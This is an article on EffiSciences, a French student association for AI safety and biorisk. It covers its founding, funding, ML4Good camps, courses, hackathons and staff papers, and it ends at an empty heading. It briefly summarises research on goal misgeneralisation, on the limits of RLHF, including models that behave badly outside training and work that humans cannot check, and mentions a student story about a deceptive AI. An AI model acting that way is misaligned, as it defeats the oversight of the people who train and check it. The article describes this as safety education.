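# EffiSciences: a French student research association and the origin of CeSIA

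## The founding of EffiSciences, its three causes and its funders, 2022–2023

EffiSciences is a French non-profit association that encourages students and researchers to work on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Students and young researchers, several of them from the écoles normales supérieures, started it in January 2022. Most of its work has been on AI, and in 2024 its AI safety unit gave rise to a separate organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA).

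The écoles normales supérieures (ENS) train future academics. They are grandes écoles, selective schools that exist alongside France's ordinary universities. Most of their science students get in through a competitive examination after two years of preparatory classes that focus heavily on mathematics. The Paris school, known as ENS Ulm after its street, has sister schools at Paris-Saclay and in Lyon.

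AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. On the technical side, alignment researchers study how to make a system pursue the goals its designers intended, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Others work on laws, standards and company practice. People in the field worry most about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

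EffiSciences mostly does field-building, which means recruiting, teaching and placing people so that a young research field grows. Field-builders may do little research themselves. They succeed if they bring in people who would otherwise have done something else. In mid-2023, Dana, Segerie and Berthet reviewed the association's first year of AI work in a post on the LessWrong forum. They described a pipeline called ExTRA, in which a student hears about the problem (exposure), learns the engineering (technical upskilling), starts doing research, and eventually helps make AI systems safer (alignment). EffiSciences concentrated on the first two steps and planned to leave most of the last one, including the promotion of concrete governance measures, to other organisations.

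### Why the founders chose France

EffiSciences made its case for working in France in a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations and grants. It wrote that France had some of the world's best researchers, especially in mathematics and computer science, but no AI safety pipeline until EffiSciences began to build one. Dana and colleagues wrote of "neglected potential", because most of the country's top students had not yet heard about the most dangerous risks from AI.

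An unflattering detail in the 2023 review supports the association's claim that its field was empty, though it had an incentive to say so because it was asking for money. Many of the strong students who took its AI safety course wanted an internship in France afterwards and could not find one related to AI safety. Internships were therefore missing as well as teaching. The appeal on Manifund said that one of the most likely ways for the whole project to fail was that EffiSciences would train people who then struggled to find an internship or a job.

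AI ethics already had academic approval in France, so professors could teach it and get support for research on it. Dana and the other founders thought that the most scientifically grounded parts of AI safety could gain the same approval. Students would then no longer have to choose between an academic career and AI safety, making it much easier to enter the field.

EffiSciences, a small association with little money, went first to a handful of elite schools because it also believed that most of a field-builder's impact comes from very few people. Dana and colleagues thought they could often recognise these people in advance by their exceptional ability or motivation. They argued that internships and doctoral places were so scarce that only such people were likely to get one. They formed this view after a single year, and it is partly self-fulfilling, since a group that recruits at ENS will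 find its successes there.

### Founders, leaders and mission

The founders left no agreed list of themselves, so their names have to be pieced together from short biographies. Siméon Campos is listed as a co-founder in both the OECD's profile *Siméon Campos* and the Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*. Jérémy Andréoletti, then a doctoral student in computational biology at ENS in Paris, also claims to be a co-founder in a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum. The third name is Tom David, a social science graduate of ENS de Lyon. The biographies differ on how much David did. According to Knowledge4Policy's *Tom David*, on a European Commission website, David had a "pivotal role" in the founding. Institut Montaigne's *Tom David*, from the Paris think tank that David joined in February 2023, uses the more modest "contributed to launching".

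None of the three remained central to the association for long, and all went into AI policy. Campos founded SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, and joined the international and European bodies that write technical standards for AI. David worked at the research centre of the gendarmerie's officer school, then at Institut Montaigne on the risks and opportunities of AI. Andréoletti finished a thesis on modelling evolution and became head of research at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a French AI security organisation, according to a later profile under the name Jeremy A.

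By the 2023 review, EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees, with Florent Berthet as director. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie ran the AI safety unit and, according to the funding appeal, had led most of the AI projects since the association began. Segerie had previously done research at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and at Neurospin, a brain-imaging centre near Paris, and had been chief technology officer of a start-up. Diane Letourneur headed the biorisk unit and taught a seminar on the subject at ENS in Paris.

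Dana and colleagues gave EffiSciences' stated mission as "to mobilize scientific research to overcome the most pressing issues of the century", for the sake of future generations. EffiSciences instead referred to "a more involved research" when it advertised for people to supervise its students' projects. Neither phrase is specific to AI, and some of the early work was similarly general. Andréoletti and others wrote a report on mission-driven research, which is organised around a problem in society rather than a discipline, with recommendations for different parts of the French research system. They also ran a seminar on the topic, with at least two sessions.

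The association was more specific with funders. In its appeal on Manifund, it spoke of helping promising researchers work on "AI and bio x-risks" (existential risks). The appeal did not mention climate change, the third official cause, and the team it presented had a head for AI safety and one for biorisk but none for climate.

### Biological risks and climate

The biorisk seminar at ENS was the steadiest part of the work outside AI. The association describes it as a yearly course. The fullest account, EffiSciences' autumn 2024 programme *Séminaire Biorisques*, lists eleven two-hour sessions on Tuesday evenings from 17 September to 17 December: six lectures, four events with outside speakers and a final assessment session. Students from any department could enrol without prior knowledge, and the course was worth 3 ECTS credits. Tristan Ruffiot, a doctoral student at the Institut Pasteur,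 was to teach it from material that Letourneur and three others had written.

The lectures began with disease-causing microbes and how to detect them, then moved to antibiotic resistance, which according to the programme kills 35,000 people a year in Europe. A session on new infectious diseases followed the "One Health" approach, which treats human, animal and environmental health as one system, and covered intensive farming, the loss of ecosystems and climate change as causes of rising pandemic risk. Another session covered how governments can respond to an outbreak. The session closest to the concerns of existential risk researchers was on laboratory leaks, bioterrorism and "dual-use" research, meaning promising work that could also be used to cause harm. The last lecture was about communicating science to a public that had grown more sceptical during the COVID-19 pandemic.

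The guests included Vincent Maréchal, whose subject was the French network that tracked COVID-19 through sewage. At its peak, the network covered about 200 treatment plants and about 40% of the population. Laurence Isnard was to speak on how a museum can exhibit epidemics without frightening its visitors, and two doctoral students were to speak on laboratory safety.

The assessment reflected the association's aims. Each student had to write about four pages proposing a project against a biological risk of their choice, and present it. The teachers would grade the project on whether it was feasible and how large its effect would be, so knowing the microbiology would not be enough to do well.

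In March 2025 the biorisk team tried a second format, a five-day residential bootcamp modelled on ML4Good, the AI safety bootcamp that EffiSciences had created. Fourteen people aged 22 to 30 took part, from eight countries. Only two had studied biology; seven came from physics, AI or engineering, four from policy and one from medicine. The programme included 14 hours of lectures, 8 of workshops and 13 of project work. The bootcamp cost €6,000, or about €430 per participant, and more than two thirds of that went on the venue.

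EffiSciences published two accounts of the camp's results on Manifund, which had contributed €1,000. The second account corrected the number of participants who had completed a project from eleven to nine, the number who had already changed direction from three to two, and the number of women from two to four. One team had come second in a youth competition run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The organisers also credited the camp with the founding of Biodefenders, an African youth organisation for biosecurity.

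The corrected account put the number of new careers in biosecurity at five to ten, and the cost of each at €200 to €400. These estimates are inconsistent. Dividing €6,000 by five to ten careers gives €600 to €1,200 each, and even a cost of €400 would require fifteen careers from fourteen participants. Either the organisers left out part of the spending or they made a mistake. Even €1,200 would be cheap for a lasting career, but seven months after a five-day camp, nobody could know which careers would last.

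Apart from the material in the biorisk lectures, the only climate activity on record is a round table on infectious disease and climate change, which Juliette Mondy was to organise at ENS on 10 December 2024.

### The grants

The main known funder of EffiSciences in these years was Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In January 2023 it recommended $9,600 for programmes that encourage students to research topics related to existential risks, such as AI alignment, biological risks and climate change. At that point it described EffiSciences as "a university student group". A second grant, in July 2023, provided $205,000 for much the same purpose. The January date and the $205,000 figure come from Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences — Existential Risk Programs (2023)*, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's explanation.

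In its appeal on Manifund, EffiSciences named Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants as its most recent funders but did not give the amounts. The team that runs the LessWrong forum organised Lightspeed Grants in 2023 to make quick funding decisions on projects about humanity's long-term future. With both grants, EffiSciences expected its money to last until the end of April 2024, about nine months after the larger Open Philanthropy grant, and it asked for enough to continue for up to another year. It wanted to spend the new money on writing about AI safety in France, on research posts and internships, and on helping groups abroad run their own bootcamps.

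### Ties to effective altruism

Both funders belong to effective altruism or developed close to it. The movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of time and money. Its supporters usually compare causes by the size of the problem, how neglected it is and how much extra effort would help, and many have concluded that pandemics and advanced AI deserve far more attention than they get. The founders' argument that France has plenty of talent but no pipeline for it follows the same reasoning.

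The personal ties to effective altruism are just as close. Florent Berthet co-founded EA France, the movement's national organisation, before becoming director of EffiSciences. Andréoletti helped start an effective altruism group at ENS. Jonathan Claybrough, a member of the AI safety unit, gave a talk on the movement. The organisers, who announced the talk as ai-phi's *Effective Altruism*, introduced EffiSciences as "an ENS-led association".

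This network gave the new association recruits and money for a cause that French institutions were not yet funding. It also narrowed the range of people the association reached. Nine of the 14 people at the 2025 biosecurity bootcamp came through the effective altruism community and only one through a university, even though the association's purpose is to reach students. The organisers considered this a shortcoming and said they would recruit through university partnerships in future. They had also applied to the European Union's Erasmus+ programme to widen their funding, but the application failed.

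In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott note that many critics have attacked effective altruism for a flawed moral philosophy and conservative political implications. They focus on its practice, arguing that effective altruists rely on claims to scientific and technical expertise, and on ranking and measurement, to decide what counts as valuable giving and to justify it. They were not writing about EffiSciences, but the description fits it fairly well. The association reported the results of its AI programmes in "counterfactual full-time equivalents". This measure is its own estimate of how much full-time work on AI safety would not have happened without them, and it looks more exact than the judgement behind it.

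No one seems to have criticized EffiSciences by name over its ties to the movement, so there is no reply to report. But the association wrote in its appeal on Manifund that it would have a harder time attracting talented people if AI safety, or EffiSciences itself, got "a bad rap in France". It responded to this risk by talking to people on different sides of the AI debate. In particular, it tried to build bridges between people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics, two groups that it thought were getting on badly in other countries.

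## AI safety courses and the ML4Good bootcamps, 2022 onwards

In its first year, the AI safety unit tried talks, one-day courses, hackathons, study groups, a university seminar and the residential ML4Good camp. In the ExTRA pipeline, the talks and short courses exposed students to the problem and the camp taught them the engineering. Students then got stuck at the next step, research. Dana and colleagues found the existing research programmes "clogged", so they planned to offer their own internships and looked into opening a laboratory in Paris.

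They also came to think that a camp helps students at least as much by getting them started as by teaching them skills. A student who sees that they could do meaningful work within two years has a reason to learn the other skills they need.

Both main programmes depended heavily on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. In a 2026 CV, Segerie claims to have designed the ML4Good curriculum and led the first French camps. Segerie was also the main teacher of the university course, the Turing Seminar, and made its slides, which numbered about 1,001. So that groups abroad could run the camp, EffiSciences offered them its programme, coding notebooks, logistical advice and, if they wanted, teachers.

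### Ten days at an ML4Good camp

ML4Good stands for Machine Learning for Good. EffiSciences usually rented a lodge in the countryside for two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. The camp was free, and the organisers could help with travel costs. In *ML for Good*, its flyer for an early edition, EffiSciences asked applicants for strong motivation, a little coding experience, a year of higher education that included mathematics, and a wish to improve the world. It told anyone unsure about the coding to apply anyway.

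Trainees coded about seven hours a day for most of the camp. According to the flyer, they began by using PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, to write a network that recognises images. On the second day they wrote the algorithms that adjust a network during training. They then practised attacking networks, for instance by altering an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it.

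Trainees spent the third day writing GPT-2 from scratch to learn what each part does. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it uses the transformer design, as most current language models do. On the fourth day, trainees experimented with language models. They spent the morning of the fifth day on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and had the afternoon free.

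The sixth day covered interpretability. Trainees generated images that strongly activate a chosen part of a vision network, which hints at what that part detects. They also tried the "logit lens" on language models, a way to read a model's provisional prediction of the next word partway through its computation.

In the evenings the teachers summarised AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the risks of advanced AI, and gave talks on the research literature. Visiting machine learning researchers presented their work. On the seventh day trainees switched from coding to reading, and compared research on systems like today's with more theoretical approaches. The next morning they chose a small project, and they had a day and a half to work on it.

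EffiSciences took much of the technical programme from MLAB, a three-week bootcamp run by the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research in Berkeley, California. The first edition, in January 2022, had 28 participants, and Redwood expected about 40 at the second. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and readings. The organisers believed that people learn faster by building many small things than by reading papers or trying to reproduce them in full, because they find out much sooner whether they have understood.

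EffiSciences compressed this technical programme into ten days. ML4Good required only some coding experience, whereas Redwood wanted strong programmers. With less time and preparation, its trainees could hardly reach the same depth. Dana and colleagues accepted this because they thought most of the impact came from getting people started in the field, and they preferred to continue the training afterwards through study groups and hackathons. In its *Application to become an AI Safety Project Mentor*, EffiSciences also looked for researchers who would meet small groups of students every week for about three months.

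Redwood also hired three participants and three teaching assistants from its first bootcamp. EffiSciences had few such positions to offer, and a shorter syllabus could not make up for that.

Participants' accounts support the claim that the camp motivates people more than it trains them. *Reflections on ML4Good*, an account of the 2024 German camp, warmly recommends it but says that nobody could become "even remotely competent" in technical AI safety in ten days. The participant most valued the time to reflect on what to do next, followed by the friendships. Only about half the programme was technical by then, and the participant wanted more technical content. *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* describes the British camp in March 2024, where activities ran from 9am to 9pm on most days. This participant had taken an online AI safety course two years earlier and come away defeatist,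 and hoped the camp would speed up slow progress at learning alone.

### The Turing Seminar

The Turing Seminar was a for-credit university course on similar material, with ten two-hour sessions. Segerie started with what the best AI systems could do, then covered how such systems might cause serious harm, and ended with interpretability, first for vision networks and then for transformers.

In between, the sessions dealt with the main problems of alignment research. The teachers of the ENS Ulm course listed several in a draft chapter that EffiSciences shared for comment. These included reward misspecification, where designers reward a system for the wrong thing; goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations; and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can no longer easily check.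 The course also covered governance.

EffiSciences taught the seminar three times in the first year, to 40 students in all. It ran at ENS Ulm, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA (Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage), a machine learning master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay that Dana and colleagues counted as a separate university. The MVA was the most valuable place to teach, since many of its students go on to become leading AI researchers.

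Five of the seminar's 40 students wanted to train further afterwards, and two were going to teach the course the following year. At ML4Good, 16 of 36 participants became highly involved. This comparison favors the camp because people who give up ten days to study AI safety are already more committed than those who pick a course for credit. Dana and colleagues blamed the seminar's low recruitment partly on the shortage of internships in France.

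They kept the seminar because it improved their standing with the universities and showed that interpretability was mature enough to teach. Their relationship with the universities also let them work with researchers who set an AI safety topic as the final exam in their own courses. The seminar has since grown. *Impact*, a page of usage figures from CeSIA's online textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, reports about 100 students a year at the two ENS schools.

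In late 2024, EffiSciences' successor, CeSIA, called the seminar the only accredited course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. It also suggested, with a question mark, that the course might be the first in continental Europe. Segerie's CV later called it the first such course in the European Union, without the question mark, and so did a biography that AI-Phi, a discussion group on AI and philosophy, published for a talk in February 2026. The claim may well be true, since few universities taught the subject in 2022, but it comes from the people who created the course.

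### Training days and talks

The unit also condensed the seminar into a single day, with less technical detail and many exercises. It held three of these training days for 45 students. Food for the event cost €100, and Dana and colleagues thought the format was a cheap way to learn a lot and a good way to choose who should go on to ML4Good.

Talks reached more people than any other format, but of the roughly 250 students who heard an introduction to AI risk, only about ten were still in touch by mid-2023. The speakers adapted talks by Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, for people who knew little machine learning. Dana and colleagues concluded that a talk gives students no quick way to respond, and that drawing someone in takes a one-to-one conversation. Talks for researchers served a different purpose: they brought senior academics together and led to collaborations. Guests included Stuart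 Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

### Measuring the first year

The unit compared its programmes by estimating how much extra work each had brought about, measured in counterfactual full-time equivalents. A student who now works half-time on AI safety counts as 0.5 if they would have done none of that work without the camp, but as zero if they would have done it all anyway.

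Dana and colleagues credited the two French ML4Good camps with 7.4 full-time equivalents, or 3.7 per camp. Sixteen people were highly involved, so each counted on average as a little under half a full-time worker. Being "highly involved" could mean having a job, doing an internship or working on policy, but also further study, writing blog posts or helping to teach a course.

Their totals for all programmes were 700 students reached, 43 people highly engaged and 23 equivalents. These figures are less exact than they look. Dana and colleagues explain in a footnote that they also counted the unit's founders, for AI safety work they would not have done without it. That work resulted from creating the unit, not from its teaching. Including the founders may explain why they counted 43 people as highly engaged but only 30 of the 700 students as already turning their careers towards AI safety. They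 also describe the 23 equivalents as the time the 43 people spend working, which equals the counterfactual figure only if none of them would have done any of that work without EffiSciences. They left out people who attended camps abroad, which lowers the totals.

The camps look cheap by this measure. At about €900 a participant, 36 places cost roughly €32,400, or about €2,000 for each highly involved person and €4,400 for each equivalent.

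The €900 may not include the teachers' and organisers' time. Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, gave later figures in an interview with Gaspar. An average camp cost about €30,000 for around 20 people, or €1,500 each, and staff were the largest expense. She thought the early camps had probably cost more than the later ones, because the organisers had to plan each one from scratch. The €900 figure is therefore hard to explain unless volunteers did much of the work or the budget left out salaries. At €1,500 a place, the first two camps would have cost about €3,400 per highly involved person and €7,300 per equivalent.

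The "counterfactual" claim is more questionable than the cost. EffiSciences made its own estimate of what participants would otherwise have done, without a comparison group, and looked only at the "coming months". So a person who studied AI safety full time for six months and then took an ordinary engineering job could count as much as one who stayed in the field for decades.

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety online, followed its students for longer and claimed much less credit. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 graduates of that year's course were working roughly full time on AI safety by 2024, up from 18 when the course started. After comparing their survey answers with the career plans they had given in 2022, BlueDot concluded that only 20 of the 105 newcomers, about one in five, would not be in the field without the course. If the same share held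 for ML4Good's 16, the first two camps would have brought about three people into the field, at a cost of more than €10,000 each.

The true share was probably higher in France, because French students in 2022 had almost no alternative. BlueDot's students had found an online course for themselves, and many could presumably have found another way into the field. Still, the fivefold difference between the number of people who entered the field and the number who did so because of a course is a good reason to treat 7.4 as an optimistic guess.

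### ML4Good outside France

ML4Good spread quickly because its participants could copy it. The Lausanne AI Alignment group, which grew out of the first French camp, organised a Swiss edition in February 2023. EffiSciences then helped Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner set one up in Germany. The French camp held near Paris from 31 July to 9 August 2023 was open to applicants from other countries. In an early count, Segerie listed three camps in France, two in Switzerland and one in Germany.

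The ninth camp took place in Brazil in July 2024, in partnership with the Condor Initiative. CeSIA credited the camp with starting or reviving four AI safety groups in Latin America, which suggests that a camp can matter more where there are few other AI safety activities. By then ML4Good had also won funding from Erasmus+, which turned down the biosecurity organisers' application. Local partners did much of the work, and ML4Good told prospective organisers to expect about 150 hours of it over four months, including the camp.

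Until 2024 ML4Good was a loose network of enthusiasts who organised one camp at a time. That year it began to turn into a separate organisation under Nia Gardner, one of the organisers of the German camp. ML4Good's *Governance Curriculum Developer & Lead Instructor*, a job advertisement, says the change was made so that ML4Good could employ full-time staff and raise money for longer periods. Open Philanthropy, which had already supported ML4Good in May 2024, recommended another £114,504 in January 2025, according to its *ML4Good* (2025). Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, records a later grant of £709,496 over two years.

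ML4Good grew more slowly than it had hoped. In 2025 Oliveira spoke of 12 camps that year, with only two full-time staff and everyone else on contract. By August, when ML4Good published the job advertisement *Executive Director / Co-Executive Director* (2025), it expected to hold nine, in Europe, South America, Singapore and Canada. It had run 15 camps in total and had more than 300 alumni. The AI Safety Atlas puts its reach at 250 people a year, which would take 12 or 13 camps of the usual size.

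According to Segerie's 2026 CV, others have replicated the programme more than 20 times. The AI-Phi biography from February 2026 gives 15, which is probably out of date. The higher number is plausible, since ML4Good announced spring camps in Western Europe, Central Europe, Canada and South Africa, and ML4Good (2026) announced four more in Britain and France for September and October.

The camp now lasts eight days and has two versions, one technical and one on governance and strategy. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025) announced the first governance camp, which was scheduled for July 2025 and required no technical knowledge. Oliveira expected about 40% of its curriculum to come from the technical camp, with added material on the European Union's AI Act and on talking to lawmakers and the public. At the Colombian camp, ML4Good set aside time in the last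 days for career planning and individual mentoring.

ML4Good has also moved away from students. Oliveira said the board expected powerful AI to arrive sooner than it had before, and wanted people who could contribute without several more training programmes. Professionals are also easier to place in jobs. About 130 to 150 people apply for the 20 places at a typical camp. The staff added a 15-minute interview when language models made written applications harder to judge, and they use it mainly to test motivation. Finding motivated people outside the AI safety community remained one of their main difficulties.

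In 2026 ML4Good asked applicants to have taken a first step, such as finishing a course or reading widely, whereas the French students of 2022 needed only some coding and mathematics. The new participants are probably better prepared for a job in AI safety, but they are also more likely to find one without the camp, so the estimates from 2023 cannot be assumed to apply to them.

Segerie reports that 98% of participants would recommend the camp. ML4Good lists the European AI Office, Britain's AI Safety Institute and MATS, a research training programme, among its alumni's employers, but does not say how many alumni work at each. According to Segerie's CV, "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. ML4Good had only a little over 300 alumni in August 2025, so either a very large share of them changed careers or many of the hundreds came through CeSIA's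 other programmes.

No evaluation like BlueDot's seems to exist for ML4Good, but one would be possible. Participants agree to answer surveys after the camp. The staff interview about 40 people for each camp and accept 20, leaving about 20 who were motivated enough to reach the interview but did not attend. Asking both groups a few years later whether they work in AI safety would give a much better estimate of the camp's effect, although the comparison would be imperfect because the staff choose the candidates they find most promising.

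## Student research projects and publications, 2022–2025

EffiSciences first had a large group of students work on a research problem in October 2022, at a hackathon it ran with 42 AI, the AI club of the Paris programming school École 42. About 150 students came, according to Dana and colleagues, and the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong gave talks. A second hackathon, held online with the Collège de France, a public research institution in Paris, lasted two months and counted as an assignment for an AI course.

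### The distribution-shift challenge

Both hackathons were about distribution shift, which happens when the data a system processes in use differ from its training data. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), the web page for the online challenge, explains the problem with a medical example. A network was trained to recognise collapsed lungs from labelled X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already received treatment, so their X-rays also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the lung expand again. A drain is visually much simpler than a collapsed lung, and the network learned to detect drains instead. It would therefore classify untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, as healthy.

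EffiSciences recreated this trap with photographs. It took faces from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures, and printed the word "old" or "young" over each one. The word always matched the face in the 20,000 labelled images, but only half the time in the about 70,000 unlabelled ones. Participants had to sort the unlabelled images by the age of the face and were scored on the share they got right.

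A small example shows why this is hard. Take 100 labelled images, 50 of young faces marked "young" and 50 of old faces marked "old". One classifier judges the face and ignores the word, while another reads the word and ignores the face. Both get all 100 right. The labels give no reason to prefer either, and a million more images of the same two kinds would not help. Now give both classifiers 100 test images, in the proportions that EffiSciences used:

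| Face | Printed word | Images | Face classifier | Word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | "young" | 25 | Young | Young |
| Old | "old" | 25 | Old | Old |
| Young | "old" | 25 | Young | Old |
| Old | "young" | 25 | Old | Young |

The face classifier still gets everything right. The word classifier gets 50% right, no better than chance. A real network is likely to end up closer to the word classifier, because a printed word is easier to recognise than a person's age.

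As a baseline, EffiSciences offered DivDis, a method that Lee, Yao and Finn published in 2022. DivDis trains a network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled images, but a penalty pushes the heads to rely on different information. One head might then learn to use the face and another the word, and a person can test them and keep the better one. DivDis scored 97% on a practice set that used hair colour instead of age, but only 64% when trained on part of the real set.

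The 64% score is worse than it sounds because half the test images have matching words, and the overall score averages the results on matching and conflicting images. If DivDis got every matching image right, it got only 28% of the conflicting ones right and followed the printed word in the other 72%. If it got 90% of the matching images right, it got 38% of the conflicting ones right, which is still worse than guessing.

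The rules banned labelling images by hand, using other datasets, and using pre-trained models other than those trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But participants could submit several times and use their scores to test different hypotheses. In the example above, a team could infer from a score near 50% that its classifier was relying on the word. Some outside information is unavoidable, because no algorithm can work out from the labelled images alone whether the organisers care about faces or words. The rules did not cover a subtler case raised by one reader of the announcement, EffiSciences' *New hackathon*, who asked whether picking out the parts of an ImageNet model that respond to faces and training a classifier on them would count as hand labelling.

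In the same announcement, EffiSciences called the problem "a sub-problem of alignment that is particularly actionable". The problem is a simple case of goal misgeneralisation, which the Turing Seminar also covered. EffiSciences took the idea from HappyFaces, a benchmark by the company Aligned AI that Armstrong had helped write.

Franck Zibi won the challenge, Jérémie Dentan came second, and Louis Schweisthal and Thomas Duboudin shared third place. Challenge Data's *Winners of the 2023 season* (2023), from the ENS website that hosted the competition, gives no scores, so it is unclear how far anyone improved on 64%. Zibi also came first or joint first in four other challenges that season, on dolphin and whale clicks, rainfall, share prices and crowding on trains. The challenge evidently attracted strong competitors, but there is little reason to think it turned them into alignment researchers.

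### What the hackathons cost

Dana and colleagues reported that the two hackathons cost about €12,000 and led three people to become highly involved. The organisers thought they "could have done way better". If they did it again, they would hold a "thinkathon", where students would think in depth about the risks of AI instead of spending their time on PyTorch.

The hackathons cost about €80 per student, compared with €900 for a place at an ML4Good camp. But only 2% of the hackathon students became highly involved, compared with 44% at the camps, so each highly involved person cost about €4,000, twice as much as at ML4Good. The difference falls to about €600 if a camp place really cost €1,500, as later ML4Good figures suggest. The comparison also leaves out the hackathons' effect on EffiSciences' reputation. They were big enough that many people and institutions in France heard of the association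 for the first time, which may have been worth a good part of the €12,000 spent on them, as it was less than a year old.

### Study groups and mentors

To continue the training after ML4Good, the organisers launched the Lovelace programme in November 2022. Four groups of five students were to work on AI safety projects and meet every week. Most had already been to a camp. The students were supposed to hold each other to account so that the groups would need less mentoring.

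It did not work. The groups that met remotely had trouble finding times and soon stopped meeting. Some students gave up once they were on their own, for lack of time or motivation. They could ask the organisers for help but did not. Dana and colleagues advised anyone trying something similar to set a minimum amount of weekly work and provide mentoring at least every three weeks.

This failure weakens the case for a ten-day camp. A camp can leave students highly motivated, but the Lovelace students lost that motivation within months and had no supervisor to notice. By mid-2023 the organisers had found a simpler format that worked better. Every Friday they met at ENS Ulm for a talk, a discussion and an afternoon or evening of working side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months.

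EffiSciences looked for outside mentors who would give each group of one to three students an hour or two a week on a technical or conceptual project. It told potential mentors that they would have "a significant chance to create a new AI Safety researcher" and encouraged people who doubted their skills to apply anyway, which suggests that experienced supervisors were scarce.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie did much of the supervision, mentoring projects at ML4Good and several hackathons, including one at Meta's offices, as well as groups from École Polytechnique. Polytechnique students do a long scientific project in a team as part of their degree, so unlike the Lovelace groups, they can work on an AI safety topic without spending extra time and have a deadline enforced by the school.

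### Weekend research

EffiSciences had more success with hackathons from Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions in AI safety. Apart let local groups host its events, and EffiSciences had hosted four by mid-2023, one each on interpretability, mechanistic interpretability (which tries to work out the exact computations inside a network), verification and governance. EffiSciences only had to book a university room, since Apart paid for the food.

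The interpretability hackathon took place at ENS Ulm over a long weekend in November 2022. Teams of one to six people heard an online lecture by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and had until Sunday lunchtime to submit a report. Participants then rated each other's work. EffiSciences' *AI Interpretability Hackathon ENS Ulm* lists five criteria: interpretability, novelty, generality, reproducibility and relevance to safety, which counted double.

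Dana and colleagues reported three prizes for EffiSciences' teams: first and fourth place in interpretability and second in governance. The governance prize looks the most impressive, since Apart Research's *AI Governance* lists 47 entries. About 70 people, online and from five cities including Paris, submitted 25 projects to the November interpretability hackathon, but *Results from the interpretability hackathon* does not connect any of the four winning teams with EffiSciences. The interpretability prizes may come from the later event on mechanistic interpretability.

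None of the teams had finished and published a paper by mid-2023, which is not surprising after two days of work. Dana and colleagues valued these weekends mainly as a way for students who already knew the field to begin research. In the November survey, the 28 respondents already put their average chance of working on interpretability at 52.5% before the weekend, and this rose to 60% after it.

Some events reached newcomers to AI safety. *A Weekend on Neural Network Interpretability* is a participant's account of a two-day event that EffiSciences organised in Paris in May 2023. The participant describes it as a "first 'formal' introduction to AI safety" after hearing friends talk about it and watching videos.

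*Results from the Turing Seminar hackathon* gives the fullest record of student work, covering the weekend that closed the seminar in November 2023. It reports that 44 students submitted 28 projects, mostly summaries or reviews on subjects such as the European Union's AI Act, the safety plans of DeepMind and OpenAI, and China's AI policy. One student wrote a short story about a deceptive AI. Students had chosen their own topics the year before. In 2023 the organisers provided a list, and they thought this improved the work.

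A few students did experiments. In a weekend project, David Heurtel-Depeiges applied dictionary learning, a method Anthropic had published for language models the month before, to a network that recognises images. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so the method looks for combinations of neurons that respond to only one thing. By his own judgement, 46 of 100 random combinations had a single clear meaning, compared with 2 of 100 random neurons. A reader suggested a stricter test, in which another AI model would be given the verbal description of a combination and pick out matching images, to see whether those are the images that activate that combination.

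Gurvan Richardeau and Raphaël Pesah counted about 57,000 newspaper articles from 2023 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, and 18,000 on AI safety.

The organisers were delighted that students who had known nothing about AI safety could produce this work after two months, and thought some projects could become good blog posts. Good blog posts are a fair standard for coursework but well short of published research. The clearest case of someone moving on to research is Léo Dana, an organiser who is listed first on the 2023 review. Dana studied small transformers during an internship at Paris Dauphine University and joined the summer 2023 cohort of the research training programme MATS, then started a doctorate in deep learning theory in Paris.

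### Papers by staff

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) is the best-known paper to list EffiSciences as an affiliation. Segerie, the EffiSciences affiliate, is thirteenth of 32 authors in an international collaboration that included researchers from MIT, Harvard and Berkeley. Segerie's CV cites the paper as "Casper, Segerie et al.", which makes the role look larger than the author order suggests.

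Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to make a language model helpful and polite. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Casper and colleagues reviewed the problems at each step and separated those that better methods could fix from those that would remain. For instance, people cannot reliably judge work that is too difficult for them. A model can also behave badly in new situations even if every reward in training was correct, as in the chest-drain problem. They concluded that developers also need other safeguards, and proposed that companies disclose more about how they use the technique.

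Segerie had also argued publicly that interpretability, the subject of many EffiSciences events, was unlikely to do much to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Two Turing Seminar students wrote a rebuttal for the 2023 hackathon, and Segerie answered it in the comments. A 2024 technical report by Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon explored whether developers might use AI to write a capable system in ordinary code that people can read, instead of trying to decipher a trained network. Segerie also lists among his work BELLS, a benchmark for comparing the safeguards placed around language models. Four researchers presented it at a machine learning conference workshop in 2024, and the OECD includes it in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

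### The AI Safety Atlas

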